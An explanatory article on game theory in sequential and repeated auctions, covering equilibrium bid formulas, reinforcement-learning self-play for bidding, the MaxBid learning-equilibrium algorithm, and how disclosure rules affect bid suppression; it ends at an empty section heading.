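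In a series of clock auctions where bidders see each other leave, every item sells for the same price. When three bidders with limits of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 compete for two items, the bidder with the lowest limit leaves the first auction at 0.3. Two bidders then remain for two items, so both leave at once and a draw decides who gets the first item. The second auction also stops at 0.3. If the bidders had stayed in up to their limits, which is the dominant strategy in a single clock auction, the first price would have doubled to 0.6.

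### What the formulas depend on

The assumption that each bidder needs only one item matters because a buyer who wants several may again gain from demand reduction, here by losing an early auction. Suppose bidder A wants two items and values each at 7, bidder B wants one and has a limit of 5, and both know these values. If A wins the first of two second-price auctions, it has to pay 5 in the second. If B wins the first, B leaves and A gets the second item for nothing. A earns (7 − *p*) + 2 in total if it wins the first auction at a price of *p*, and 7 if it loses, so it bids only 2 in that auction. B wins the first item for 2, and the price then falls to 0.

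Prices can also rise when bidders want several items. *Sequential Auctions with Multi-Unit Demand* shows theoretically that prices rise in its setting, but finds that they fell on average in the experimental data. If bidders want an item in every round, no one leaves after winning, and they can react to each other's past bids throughout the series.

Both formulas contain *K*, so a bidder who does not know how many items are coming cannot use them. Suppose three bidders are in a second-price auction, and there is a 50% chance that a second item will follow. For a bidder with limit *v* who narrowly loses the first round, the chance to win a second item is worth *v*/4, compared with *v*/2 if the second item were certain. Each bidder therefore bids three quarters of its limit in the first round. The expected price is 0.375 for the first item and 0.25 for the second, if there is one.

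**Symmetric bidders.** As in a single auction, there is generally no formula for the equilibrium bids if the limits come from different distributions. Even when the limits come from the same distribution, bidders may follow different bidding rules. *Price expectations in IPV sequential second-price auctions* (Lebrun, 2024) describes an equilibrium for three bidders and two items in which one bidder bids 0 in the first round, whatever its limit. The other two know that they are competing only with each other in that round and that the loser will face the waiting bidder in the second, so they bid more than in the symmetric equilibrium. With uniform limits, they bid *v* − *v*²/2 instead of *v*/2. The bidders with the two highest limits still get the items, and the expected price is still 0.25 in both rounds.

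In other equilibria that Lebrun constructs, one bidder bids more aggressively than the others and can win even with the lowest limit. In one of these equilibria, where limits are uniformly distributed, this bidder bids 0.34 in the first round when its limit is 0.5, while a rival with the same limit bids 0.20. The items can then go to bidders who don't have the highest limits, and the expected price rises from the first round to the second. With three bidders and two items, the expected price can fall only if the distribution of limits has a certain kind of long upper tail, which the uniform distribution lacks.

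The derivation also assumes that bidders care only about their average gain and that their limits are independent. Milgrom and Weber show that risk-averse bidders pay extra in early rounds to avoid uncertainty about later ones, which can make prices fall from round to round. When a high estimate of an item's worth by one bidder makes high estimates by others more likely, expected prices tend to rise.

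### Learning the bids through self-play

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), exact formulas for equilibrium bids exist only for "narrow families" of limit distributions and auction formats. Self-play can replace deriving a formula. A program bids against copies of itself in many simulated auctions and adjusts its bidding rule towards whatever earned more. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler, 2023) tried this on sequential auctions with uniformly distributed limits and one more bidder than there were items.

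Pieroth and colleagues' program is a small neural network that takes a bidder's limit and the bidder's observations so far, and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution from which the simulation draws the bid. They trained it for 10,000 steps in each run, with freshly drawn limits, using either proximal policy optimization or a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE. In the symmetric experiments all bidders shared one network, which makes an equilibrium easier to find than if each bidder learned separately.

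Neither REINFORCE nor proximal policy optimization is guaranteed to converge when the rivals are also learning, but both learned bids close to the equilibrium bids. With two items and limits between 0 and 1, the bids learned by proximal policy optimization typically differed from equilibrium by 0.005 under the first-price rule and 0.007 under the second-price rule. The largest typical difference for either algorithm was 0.014, for REINFORCE with four items under the second-price rule. Rawat (2024), in *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning*, also reports near-optimal bidding from self-play in auctions with known equilibria, including some where the bidders' limits come from different distributions.

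A small difference in bids doesn't show how much money a bidder fails to earn, so Pieroth and colleagues also measured the utility loss, which is how much more the bidder could earn on average with its best strategy. Where a formula exists, they tested the learned strategy against rivals who followed the formula and compared its gains with those of a bidder who followed it too. The average loss was at most 0.0003 in every setting, while the expected gain per bidder was 0.25 with two items.

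### Searching for a better reply

For auctions without a known formula, Pieroth and colleagues built a verifier that looks for a profitable deviation. It works as follows:

1. Keep the rivals' learned strategies fixed.
2. Divide the bidder's possible limits and observations into cells, and its possible bids into a grid.
3. Draw about two million sets of limits, and simulate what happens after every bid on the grid in every round.
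4. Start with the last round and pick the bid with the highest average gain in each cell. Then do the same for the round before, assuming that the bidder will use those last-round bids.
5. Subtract the learned strategy's average gain from the gain of the strategy found in this way.

The table gives the result for the auctions with known formulas, averaged over ten training runs.

| Auction | Items | REINFORCE | Proximal policy optimization |
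|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 2 | 0.0013 | 0.0003 |
| First-price | 4 | −0.0005 | −0.0016 |
| Second-price | 2 | 0.0033 | 0.0020 |
| Second-price | 4 | 0.0050 | 0.0039 |

Even the largest figure, 0.0050, is only about 1.5% of the expected gain of one third in that auction. A true loss can't be below zero, but some figures are negative because the search uses a grid of bids and misses part of the possible gain if the best reply lies between two grid points. Using too few simulations has the opposite effect and overstates the gain, because the search picks bids that did well by chance.

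With a fine enough grid and enough simulations, the estimate becomes an upper bound on the gain from any smooth deviation. The proof requires that small changes in what bidders do or observe have only small effects, which is not true of auctions because a slightly higher bid can change who wins. Pieroth and colleagues therefore tested the verifier on rivals who followed the known first-price equilibrium, where the true loss is zero. The estimated loss came close to zero with a fine grid and many simulations. The check took about two minutes for two rounds and five hours for four. In the *Technical Appendix* (2025) to the published version, they use about eight million draws by default, but a coarser grid for four-round auctions so that the calculation fits on one graphics card.

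### When the learners stop being symmetric

Pieroth and colleagues then gave each of three bidders its own network in the second-price auction for two items. Both algorithms consistently settled on an asymmetric outcome. In the first round, two bidders bid more than in the symmetric equilibrium and the third bid less. All three bid their limits in the second round. The verifier measured possible gains of only 0.0005 to 0.0009 for each bidder. Under the first-price rule, the separate networks produced roughly the symmetric bids.

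The pattern resembles Lebrun's equilibrium with one waiting bidder. If the other two bid half their limits, a bidder who sits out the first round faces the one with the lower limit in the second. It still gets an item whenever its own limit is not the lowest, and its expected gain is still 0.25, so a learning program would have no incentive to stop waiting. The learned payoffs were also almost equal, at 0.2476 for the low bidder and 0.2466 for the others, so bidding low made little difference to the payoff.

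A low utility loss thus does not determine which equilibrium the bidders have reached. Because the loss is averaged over the situations that actually arise, a poor response to a rare event hardly affects it. *Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* (2026) makes this point about its own learned bidders. All of them passed its test for a low utility loss, but some groups of four did not behave as predicted. If a threat deters rivals so well that the bidder never has to carry it out, the threat would not affect the average, even if carrying it out would be a mistake.

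## Repeated sealed bids that start at the minimum and climb

Bidders who compete repeatedly for the same kind of item can use sealed bids to recreate the rising price of a clock auction. Each bidder starts at the lowest permitted bid, and whoever loses or ties bids more in the next round. *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2006) turns this idea into an algorithm called MaxBid. It proves that if a bidder's rivals all use MaxBid and remember enough past rounds, the bidder can't raise its long-run average gain by using a different strategy, whatever the bidders' limit prices are.

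### Algorithms that are themselves in equilibrium

Research on learning in games has mostly been about the long-run outcome when every player uses a learning algorithm. For example, Hon-Snir, Monderer and Sela proved in *A Learning Approach to Auctions* that certain learners' bids in a repeated first-price auction eventually match the one-shot equilibrium. But a bidder might still have earned more with a different algorithm.

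Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, argued that this matters for software because different firms design the programs and nothing obliges them to use the same algorithm. They therefore treated the choice of algorithm as a move in a game between designers. In a learning equilibrium, no player can raise its average payoff by unilaterally switching algorithms, whichever game the players turn out to face.

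In a repeated auction, each combination of limits defines a different game. A bidder's algorithm starts with only that bidder's limit, but it has to be a best reply even when compared with algorithms chosen by someone who knows all the limits. Unlike the rule of bidding half the limit, it doesn't need probabilities for the rivals' limits.

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that learning equilibria exist for two players who can see each other's actions and payoffs. The players first try every pair of actions, then calculate a Nash equilibrium of the game they have discovered and play it from then on. If one player departs from this plan, the other keeps that player's payoff as low as it can, even if this lowers its own.

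If the players can't see each other's payoffs, there may be no learning equilibrium that gives both of them what they would earn in a Nash equilibrium. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's counterexample, the players are in one of two games, and the first player's payoffs are the same in both. In one game, the second player earns 9 in equilibrium but would earn 10 if the first player behaved as in the other game. The second player therefore always acts as though they were in the other game, and the first player can't tell the difference.

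Bidders with private limits could similarly bid as though their limits were higher or lower. A learning equilibrium for auctions has to make this unprofitable.

### The auction and the rules of MaxBid

In Ashlagi and colleagues' model, a seller auctions one unit each round under the first-price rule. Limits and bids are whole numbers from 1 to a maximum *m*, and each bidder's limit stays fixed. Tied bidders have equal chances of winning, so the model gives each an equal share of the gain.

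After each round, the auctioneer announces only the winning bid and how many bidders submitted it. A bidder who wins alone doesn't find out how much lower it could have bid and still won. The only way to find out is to bid lower in a later round and risk losing.

MaxBid bases each bid on a limited number of recent rounds. This number, the memory *φ*(*t*), can depend on the current round *t* but never shrinks. The algorithm looks for remembered rounds in which the bidder lost or tied, and takes the highest winning bid in those rounds as the highest known rival bid. The rules are:

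1. Bid 1 in the first round. A bidder with a limit of 1 bids 1 in every round.
2. After losing or tying in any remembered round, bid 1 more than the highest known rival bid, but never more than the limit minus 1.
3. After winning alone in every remembered round, bid 1 less than in the last round, but never less than 1 and never more than the limit minus 1.

The printed formula applies the third rule after a tie at 1, so both bidders would bid 1 forever. But in Ashlagi and colleagues' examples, bidders who tie at 1 bid 2 next, as the second rule requires.

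### The climb with limits of 7 and 5

Ashlagi and colleagues trace the algorithm for limits of 7 and 5:

| Round | Stronger bidder's bid | Weaker bidder's bid | Stronger bidder's gain | Weaker bidder's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The bidders tie for four rounds, and both raise their bids by 1 after each tie. After the tie at 4, the weaker bidder would gain nothing from winning at a higher bid, so it stays at 4 and the stronger one wins with 5. These final bids match the one-shot equilibrium with known limits, although neither bidder knew the other's limit.

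With other limits too, every bidder whose limit is above 1 climbs to 1 below that limit, except that a bidder who alone has the highest limit stops at the second-highest limit. If two bidders share the highest limit, both stop 1 below it.

Neither bidder gains by misrepresenting its limit here. If the weaker bidder acted as though its limit were 9, it could win only by paying at least 6, because the stronger bidder would climb to 6. If the stronger bidder acted as though its limit were 4, it would stop at 3 and lose to a bid of 4.

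Ashlagi and colleagues state that the bids stay at the equilibrium from some round on, however many rounds the bidders remember. Under the rules as written, this is true if the bidders remember every round. With a shorter memory, the stronger bidder eventually forgets the tie at 4. It then remembers only rounds it won alone, so it tries 4 again, ties and returns to 5.

If *φ*(*t*) is half of *t*, rounded down, these tests occur in rounds 9, 19, 39, 79 and so on. They become so rare that the long-run averages are still 2 for the stronger bidder and 0 for the weaker one. But if the bidders remember only the last round, the stronger one alternates between 5 and 4 forever.

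### How the weaker bidder exploits a short memory

Suppose the stronger bidder remembers only the last round, and the weaker one abandons MaxBid and repeats the bids 1, 1, 3. After a few rounds, the auction settles into this loop:

| Stronger bidder's bid | Weaker bidder's bid | Stronger bidder's gain | Weaker bidder's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

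After losing to a bid of 3, the stronger bidder bids 4 and wins alone. It then bids 3 and wins again, but when it drops to 2, it loses to another bid of 3 from the weaker bidder. The weaker bidder wins every third round and averages 2/3.

Ashlagi and colleagues compare this with the 0 that the weaker bidder would earn with MaxBid. If the stronger bidder alternates between 5 and 4, as the written rules imply, the weaker one would instead earn 0.25 from the ties at 4. The deviation is profitable in either case, so MaxBid with a one-round memory is not a learning equilibrium, even though it brings the bids to the one-shot equilibrium or within one step of it.

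The stronger bidder also benefits from the loop, with an average gain of 7/3 instead of 2. The seller's average price is 10/3 instead of 5. This is bid suppression, but it happens because the stronger bidder lowers its bid when it keeps winning, not because it is trying to collude.

The weaker bidder could do better still by bidding 1 in every round. The stronger bidder would then alternate between 2 and 1, and the weaker bidder would gain 2 every second round, an average of 1 per round. The average price would be only 1.5.

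The loop also illustrates Brafman and Tennenholtz's objection to judging algorithms by regret, which is how much more a bidder would have earned with the best single fixed bid in hindsight. Regret treats the rival's bids as fixed, although they depend on the bidder's own. Against bids of 4, 3 and 2, the weaker bidder's best fixed bid is 3, which would lose once, tie once and win once, for an average gain of 1. But if the weaker bidder bid 3 every time, the stronger one would alternate between 4 and 3, and the weaker one would average only 0.5.

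### Why the memory has to keep growing

A longer memory makes the exploitation slower. If the stronger bidder remembers the last *L* rounds, it answers a winning bid of 3 by bidding 4 for *L* rounds. It then tries 3 and 2, and the weaker bidder wins again with 3. The weaker bidder thus gains 2 every *L* + 2 rounds, an average of

2/(*L* + 2).

This is 2/3 for a memory of one round, 1/6 for ten rounds and about 0.02 for a hundred. For every fixed *L*, the average is higher than what the weaker bidder would earn with MaxBid. Ashlagi and colleagues note that similar counterexamples exist for any bounded memory.

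They prove that MaxBid is a learning equilibrium if the memory grows without limit. With a memory of *t*/2, for example, the weaker bidder could win with a bid of 3 in rounds 3, 8, 18, 38 and so on. The wait roughly doubles each time, so the bidder would win only 18 times in the first million rounds, for a total gain of 36, and its average gain per round would keep falling towards 0.

The proof works by limiting how often any deviation can pay:

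1. Take a stretch of rounds no longer than the rivals' memory. If a rival using MaxBid loses or ties, it raises its bid in the next round unless it has already reached its maximum.
2. The rival then doesn't go below the new bid for the rest of the stretch, because it still remembers why it raised.
3. Suppose the deviator has a lower limit than this rival. Each round in which it gains something pushes the rival up by at least one step. There are at most *m* steps, so the deviator can gain in at most *m* rounds.
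4. No single round is worth more than *m*, so the deviator gains at most *m*² in the whole stretch.
5. As the memory grows, the stretches become longer, but the *m*² does not. The average gain therefore falls to 0, which is what the deviator would have earned with MaxBid.

The argument for the strongest bidder is similar. With limits of 7 and 5, the stronger bidder might win a few rounds for less than 5, but each win pushes the weaker bidder's bid up towards 4. Once it reaches 4, the stronger bidder can gain at most 2 per round. To make the weaker bidder forget these losses, the stronger one would have to avoid outbidding it for the whole length of its memory, and would lose more profit by doing so than it would gain.

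### Recovering from mistakes

If bidders never forget past bids, one mistake can affect every later round. In another of Ashlagi and colleagues' examples, the limits are 7 and 3, and the bidder with the lower limit bids 5 by mistake in the first round. Both then follow MaxBid with full memory. The bidder with the higher limit remembers the 5 and bids 6 in every later round, gaining 1 each time. The other bidder never again bids more than 2, so a bid of 3 would also win and would gain 4.

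Full memory therefore gives a learning equilibrium, but not a robust one. A learning equilibrium is robust if the algorithms still form a learning equilibrium after all the bidders deviate from them for any finite number of rounds. This resembles subgame perfection, which requires strategies to remain in equilibrium after every possible history.

MaxBid is robust if its memory grows without limit and the bidders eventually forget every round. Formally, the oldest remembered round, *t* − *φ*(*t*), must never decrease and must eventually pass any given round. A memory of *t*/2 rounds meets both conditions. In the example, the stronger bidder would forget the mistaken 5 after round 2, gradually lower its bid to a tie at 2, and then bid 3.

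The table compares four memories when the bidders' limits are 7 and 5. The second column gives the weaker bidder's average gain if it waits for the stronger one to reach 2 and then wins with a bid of 3.

| Memory | Gain from waiting and winning with 3 | Learning equilibrium | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last round | 2/3 | No | No |
| Last ten rounds | 1/6 | No | No |
| Half of *t* | 0 | Yes | Yes |
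| All rounds | 0 | Yes | No |

The robust version also works if a faulty auctioneer announces the wrong winning bids for some time, perhaps in different ways for different bidders. If the announcements are correct from some round on, the bidders eventually forget the false ones, and the equilibrium survives. Recovery takes longer if the error occurs later, because the memory has grown by then. With a memory of half of *t*, a mistaken bid in round 100 affects bids until round 200.

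### What long-run averages leave out

The theorem is about the average gain over infinitely many rounds, where gains and losses in any finite period don't matter, so it doesn't account for a profitable deviation during the climb. Suppose the weaker bidder uses MaxBid with full memory, and the stronger one bids 2, then 4, then 5 from the third round on. The weaker bidder responds with bids of 1, 3, 4 and 4.

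| Round | Stronger bidder's gain with MaxBid | Stronger bidder's gain from bidding 2, 4, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 and later | 2 | 2 |

The deviation earns at least as much in every round and 3 more in total, so any bidder who gives some weight to early rounds would prefer it, however patient. The stronger bidder would have to know or guess that 5 is enough to win, but a learning equilibrium has to withstand such deviations too. MaxBid is therefore not an exact equilibrium for bidders who discount later gains.

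Ashlagi and colleagues say that their results also apply to impatient bidders, because the bids converge quickly and deviations soon stop being profitable. They refer to Brafman and Tennenholtz's efficient learning equilibrium, which allows a deviation to bring a small gain if the average gain per round soon becomes negligible. The number of rounds this takes may grow only as a polynomial in the number of actions and in the precision required. The deviation above passes this kind of test, since an extra 3 averages only 0.03 per round over 100 rounds.

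Other deviations can stay profitable for much longer if the memory grows slowly. The theorem allows a memory as short as the base-2 logarithm of *t*, which is only 18 rounds after about 260,000 rounds of bidding. The weaker bidder could then still win with a bid of 3 once every 20 rounds and average a profit of about 0.1 per round. Bidders with a memory of *t*/2 rounds would have made this unprofitable much earlier.

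The climb also takes longer when bid increments are smaller. If the limits are $7 and $5 and bids are in whole cents, the bidders tie for 499 rounds before the stronger one wins with $5. The average price over those rounds is only $2.50. An advertising exchange may run that many auctions in less than a second, but a buyer who holds one auction a month would need more than 40 years.

### Learning equilibria with lower prices

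MaxBid is one of many learning equilibria. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that any Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game can be the basis for one if the players punish deviations. Punishments can also keep bids well below the one-shot equilibrium.

Suppose there are two bidders, and bids and limits can range from 1 to 10. Each bids 1 in the first round and after any round with a winning bid of 1 or 10, and bids 10 after any other winning bid. As long as both follow this rule, they tie at 1 in every round. With limits of 7 and 5, their profits average 3 and 2 per round.

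If the stronger bidder bids 2 instead, it wins and gains 5. Its rival bids 10 in the next round, so the stronger bidder can't gain anything then and averages 2.5 over the two rounds. The weaker bidder would average 1.5 by doing the same. In general, a bidder with a limit of *v* earns (*v* − 1)/2 per round by following the rule and at most (*v* − 2)/2 by repeatedly breaking it. The rule is therefore a learning equilibrium for every combination of limits.

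It is also robust to mistakes. After one, both bidders bid 10 for one round and then return to 1. They need to remember only the last winning bid, whereas MaxBid needs a memory that keeps growing.

Carrying out the threat to bid 10 would be costly. With limits of 7 and 5, a tie at 10 costs the stronger bidder 1.5 and the weaker one 2.5 on average. The weaker bidder could avoid its loss by bidding 1 in that round, and the bids would still return to 1 afterwards. Doing so gains it nothing only because the bidders care about their long-run average, which a loss in one round doesn't change. Bidders who discount future payoffs would need a threat that they would want to carry out.

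Ashlagi and colleagues imagine an organizer who supplies algorithms that self-interested bidders are willing to follow. An auctioneer in this role would have good reason to recommend MaxBid, but with limits of 7 and 5, both bidders would earn more with the rule that keeps the price at 1. With limits of 6 and 2, the stronger bidder would earn more with MaxBid, getting 4 per round instead of 2.5. The theorem shows that climbing towards the limit can be stable, but not that bidders would agree to it.

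### Later work on discounting and modern learners

Related work does allow for discounting. Hörner and Lovo (2009), in *Belief-Free Equilibria in Games*, studied equilibria of repeated games in which each player's strategy is a best reply whatever the player believes about the others' private information. As in a learning equilibrium, players don't need to assign probabilities to that information. A follow-up, *Belief-free equilibria in games with incomplete information*, identifies the payoffs such equilibria can produce for any number of players who discount only slightly. Each player must get at least as much as it could guarantee itself, and no player may gain by acting as if its private information were different. For some information structures, no payoffs meet all the conditions. These results concern equilibrium payoffs in general and don't show that MaxBid or any other learning algorithm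 is an equilibrium for discounting bidders.

Nisan, Schapira and colleagues (2011) came closer to MaxBid in *Best-Response Auctions*, which studies bidders who repeatedly switch to whatever bid would be best against the others' current bids. If all the others do this, a bidder can do no better than to do the same. The result holds for auctions in which each bidder wants one item, and for the generalized second-price auction, which is used to sell search ads and charges each advertiser a price set by the next-highest bid. In both, the bids lead to the outcome of a generalized form of Vickrey's second-price auction. The result doesn't cover the repeated first-price auction.

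Two later papers apply learning equilibrium to reinforcement learners, though not in auctions. Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, used Q-learning to estimate the joint plan with the highest total payoff, what each player could gain by departing from it, and how low the others could hold a deviator's payoff. From these estimates, the algorithm calculates how many rounds of punishment are enough:

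(payoff from deviating − payoff from cooperating) / (payoff from cooperating − payoff under punishment), rounded up.

For two bidders with limits of 7 who tie at 1, this would be (5 − 3)/(3 − 0), or one round after rounding up. Jacq and colleagues proved that their algorithm is a learning equilibrium for symmetric repeated games. They also ran it against ordinary Q-learning and policy-gradient programs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the game of chicken, selfish behaviour eventually yielded a lower payoff than cooperation because of the punishments.

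The proof requires players to see each other's rewards and to coordinate when they explore, so that no one mistakes exploration for a deviation. Bidders with private limits don't see each other's rewards, and limits of 7 and 5 make the game asymmetric.

Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, dropped the requirement that players coordinate their exploration. Their program uses neural networks to learn a plan that maximizes total payoff. It then tests statistically whether its rival's actions are consistent with learning the same plan. If they aren't, it punishes the rival for one episode of 20 rounds.

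They tried it in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. Two copies of the program learned to cooperate, and so did a rival they had built to exploit the statistical test. These experiments don't prove that the program is a learning equilibrium. The definition still uses long-run averages, and the players still see each other's rewards.

Clifton and Riché note that such games generally have many learning equilibria, so designers have to agree on a measure of joint welfare. Both papers use the players' total payoff. In an auction, bidders who maximized their combined payoff would bid as low as possible, because the seller's revenue wouldn't count.

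Work on the learners that firms might actually use for bidding mostly doesn't address whether a bidder would earn more by replacing its learner with another algorithm. Deng and colleagues, for example, show when such learners' bids converge to a one-shot equilibrium.

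## Patient bidders under three rules on what is disclosed

When a bidder using MaxBid raises its bid to 5 after a tie at 4, it reveals that its limit is at least 6, and a rival could use that in every later round. In *Should Auctions Be Transparent?*, Bergemann and Hörner (2010) studied how bidders who take this into account bid under three disclosure rules: the auctioneer tells each bidder only whether it won, publishes the winning bid, or publishes all the bids.

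Auctioneers use all three rules. Public buyers in the United States generally have to disclose every bid, while London bus route auctions reveal only the winning bid. *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* (2026) reports that advertising exchanges also vary. Some tell a bidder only whether it won, some post the winning bid, and some report the lowest bid that would have won. The paper describes a trend towards the last of these, partly because Google has moved that way.

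### The model

The same bidders meet in an endless series of first-price auctions. Each bidder has a fixed limit, either high (*H*) or low (*L*). A bidder knows its own limit and the probability *q* that any given rival has a high one. All bidders discount later gains by the same factor *δ* per round and maximize their discounted average gain.

Suppose there are two bidders, each bidder's limit is 7 with probability ¾ and 5 with probability ¼, and *δ* is 0.9. Bids don't have to be whole numbers, so Bergemann and Hörner add a special bid, "just above 5", that costs 5 but beats a bid of 5.

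In a single auction, a low-limit bidder bids 5. A high-limit bidder has to randomize, because a rival that could predict its bid would bid slightly more. If it bids just above 5, it beats only a low-limit rival and gains 2 with probability ¼, or 0.5 on average. Every other bid it uses must earn the same, so the probability *F*(*b*) that a rival bids less than *b* must satisfy

*F*(*b*) × (7 − *b*) = 0.5, or *F*(*b*) = 0.5/(7 − *b*).

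This reaches 1 at a bid of 6.5, so high-limit bidders bid between 5 and 6.5. The average price is 6.125. With *n* rivals, the general formula is

*F*(*b*) = (1 − *q*) × [(*H* − *L*)/(*H* − *b*)]^(1/*n*).

### Why collusive strategies are left out

Patient bidders can collude under any of the three rules, for instance by bid rotation. To isolate the effect of disclosure, Bergemann and Hörner consider only strategies that depend on what the bidders believe about each other's limits, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. So a bidder can respond to what a rival's past bid revealed, but can't punish the rival for making it.

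The analysis adds two assumptions. First, low-limit bidders always bid their limit, which keeps the price from falling below 5. Second, once two high-limit bidders both know that they have high limits, and each knows that the other knows, they bid 7 from then on and gain nothing. Revealing a high limit to another high-limit bidder is therefore as costly as it could be. Real bidders in that position would have good reason to look for a more profitable alternative.

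### When bidders learn only whether they won

If both bidders bid 5 in every round and the coin breaks the tie, a high-limit bidder gains 1 per round on average. If it bids just above 5 instead, it wins every round and gains 2, and its rival attributes the losses to the coin. Making low bids that don't depend on the limit, which economists call pooling, is therefore never an equilibrium under this rule, for any *q*, *δ* or number of bidders.

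The argument relies on the loser's beliefs not changing after any run of losses, since in the model any such run is possible by chance. A real bidder would become suspicious after losing 20 coin tosses in a row, which happens only about once in a million times if the coin is fair.

Bergemann and Hörner construct an equilibrium in which high-limit bidders always bid more than low-limit ones. They randomize only in the first round, and their later bids follow from their first bid and whether it won. The table shows an example in which both limits are 7.

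| Round | First winner's bid | First loser's bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.54 | 5.22 |
| 2 | 6.11 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 6.01 | 5.75 |
| 4 | 5.91 | 5.75 |
| 5 | 5.79 | 5.75 |
| 6 | 5.66 | 5.75 |
| 7 and later | 7 | 7 |

After the first round, both bids jump. The winner then lowers its bid a little each round, while the loser keeps its bid constant. In round 6 the winner's bid falls below the loser's, and the bidder that had been losing wins. Both bidders now know that both limits are 7, and neither gains anything in later rounds.

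If the rival's limit had been 5, the winner would have continued down through 5.51, 5.35 and 5.18, and bid just above 5 from round 10 on. MaxBid reaches the same price with limits of 7 and 5, but from below.

**Probing downwards.** The winner lowers its bid to find out how low it can go and still win. Suppose it has just won with a bid of 6 after the first round. Because a loser's bid stays constant, the winner can bid 6 forever and gain 1 per round. If it drops to just above 5, there is a 50% chance that the rival has a low limit and the winner gains 2 per round forever. Otherwise it loses, reveals its own high limit and gains nothing more. Both plans have an expected gain of 1 per round, as does dropping to any bid in between.

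The winner would therefore accept any pace of decline, but the loser would not. A loser with a high limit can make only one profitable purchase before the bids go to 7. If it raises its bid, it catches the winner sooner, but it pays more if the winner was about to drop below the loser's old bid anyway. The loser would want to lower its bid if the winner came down faster and raise it if the winner came down more slowly. At the equilibrium pace, the loser does best to wait.

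**The bid formulas.** Let *x* be the probability that a rival's first bid is lower than the bidder's own. With two bidders, a high-limit loser bids

*H* − (1 − *q*)(*H* − *L*)/*x*

in every later round. In the table, the loser's first bid has an *x* of 0.4, so it then bids 7 − 0.5/0.4 = 5.75. The exact formula for the winner is long, but replacing *x* with *xδ*ᵗ gives a close approximation to its bid *t* rounds after the first, until the bid reaches *L*. The winner in the table has an *x* of 0.625, and the approximation is never more than 0.04 away from its exact bids.

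First-round bids are lower than in a single auction. The highest is

*H* − (1 − *q*)(*H* − *L*)[1 − *δ* ln(1 − *q*)],

which is 5.88 in the example instead of 6.5. This may seem odd, since the first winner ends up in a better position than the loser. But a win with a low bid is more informative, because it shows that the rival bid even less. A higher first bid wins more often and reveals less, and these effects on the gains from staying the winner cancel exactly. It also lowers the chance of becoming the loser who later makes one cheap purchase.

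**Patience slows the decline.** When waiting costs the loser little, the winner has to come down very slowly to keep it from lowering its bid. With a *δ* of 0.99, the first winner in the table would take about 91 rounds to reach 5, instead of 9. More frequent auctions don't speed this up, because they also make each round's wait cheaper. If *r* is the interest rate, even the highest bidder reaches the low limit after a time of

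(1/*r*) × ln[1/(1 − *q*)],

in the limit of very frequent auctions. At 5% a year and a *q* of ¾, that is about 28 years, even if the bidders meet every millisecond. Bidding programs that revise their bids every few rounds would not behave like this unless something made them extraordinarily cautious.

The seller does almost as well as in a single auction. The average price is 6.03 when *δ* is 0.9 and 6.11 when *δ* is 0.99, and it approaches 6.125 as *δ* nears 1. The item always goes to a bidder with the highest limit.

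### When all bids are public

If the auctioneer publishes every bid and high-limit bidders still bid more than 5 in the first round, their limits are common knowledge from the second round on. A high-limit bidder earns an average of 0.5 per round, because it profits only if its rival has a low limit.

It can earn more by bidding 5 in the first round and pretending to have a low limit. What this costs or gains depends on the rival:

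- **The rival's limit is 5 (probability ¼).** The bidder ties in the first round, so it loses half of a gain of 2. From then on it wins every round at just above 5, as it would have done anyway. Weighted by its probability and by the discount factor, the loss is 0.025 per round.
- **The rival's limit is 7 (probability ¾).** The rival has revealed this and believes that it faces a low-limit bidder, so it bids just above 5 in the second round. The bidder outbids it slightly and gains almost 2, once. The weighted gain is 0.135 per round.

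Hiding therefore earns 0.61 instead of 0.5. Economists call this incentive to hide the ratchet effect, a term from work on agents who hold back because a principal would demand more of them if it knew what they could do. In the auction, rivals play the principal's role, because a bidder that looks weak faces lower bids later.

With *n* + 1 bidders, high-limit bidders are willing to reveal themselves at once only if

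*q* ≤ 1/[1 + (*n* + 1)*δ*].

This is 0.36 in the example, well below the actual ¾.

**Pooling at a low bid.** If both bidders instead bid 5 in every round, a high-limit bidder wins half the time and gains 1 per round, twice what it earns by revealing its limit. It could take the current item by bidding just above 5, but its rival would then know its limit. A high-limit rival would keep hiding its own limit by bidding 5 with some probability in each round, and would reveal it by the fifth round at the latest. Deviating would earn the first bidder about 0.75 per round on average, less than the 1 it gains from pooling, so pooling is an equilibrium.

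This is bid suppression, and it resembles tacit collusion in that each bidder expects a higher bid to reduce its later profit. That profit falls because a better-informed rival bids differently, not because anyone plans to punish a high bid. Bergemann and Hörner therefore warn against treating low revenue under full disclosure as evidence of explicit collusion.

As *δ* nears 1, pooling is an equilibrium if *q* is above

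1 − (*n* + 1)^(−1/*n*).

The threshold is 0.5 for two bidders, 0.42 for three and 0.23 for ten, so pooling becomes easier as the number of bidders rises. With ten bidders, a high-limit bidder that competes gains only if all nine rivals have low limits. If *q* is ¼, the probability of that is 0.075 and the average gain from competing is 0.15. Winning a tenth of the items at a price of 5 gives a larger average gain of 0.2.

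If *q* lies between the range where revealing is an equilibrium and the range where pooling is, high-limit bidders randomize between bidding 5 and bidding more. With two bidders and *δ* = 0.9, this happens for *q* between 0.36 and about 0.60. Each round in which everyone bids 5 makes high limits seem less likely, until any remaining high-limit bidder does better by revealing itself.

### When only the winning bid is public

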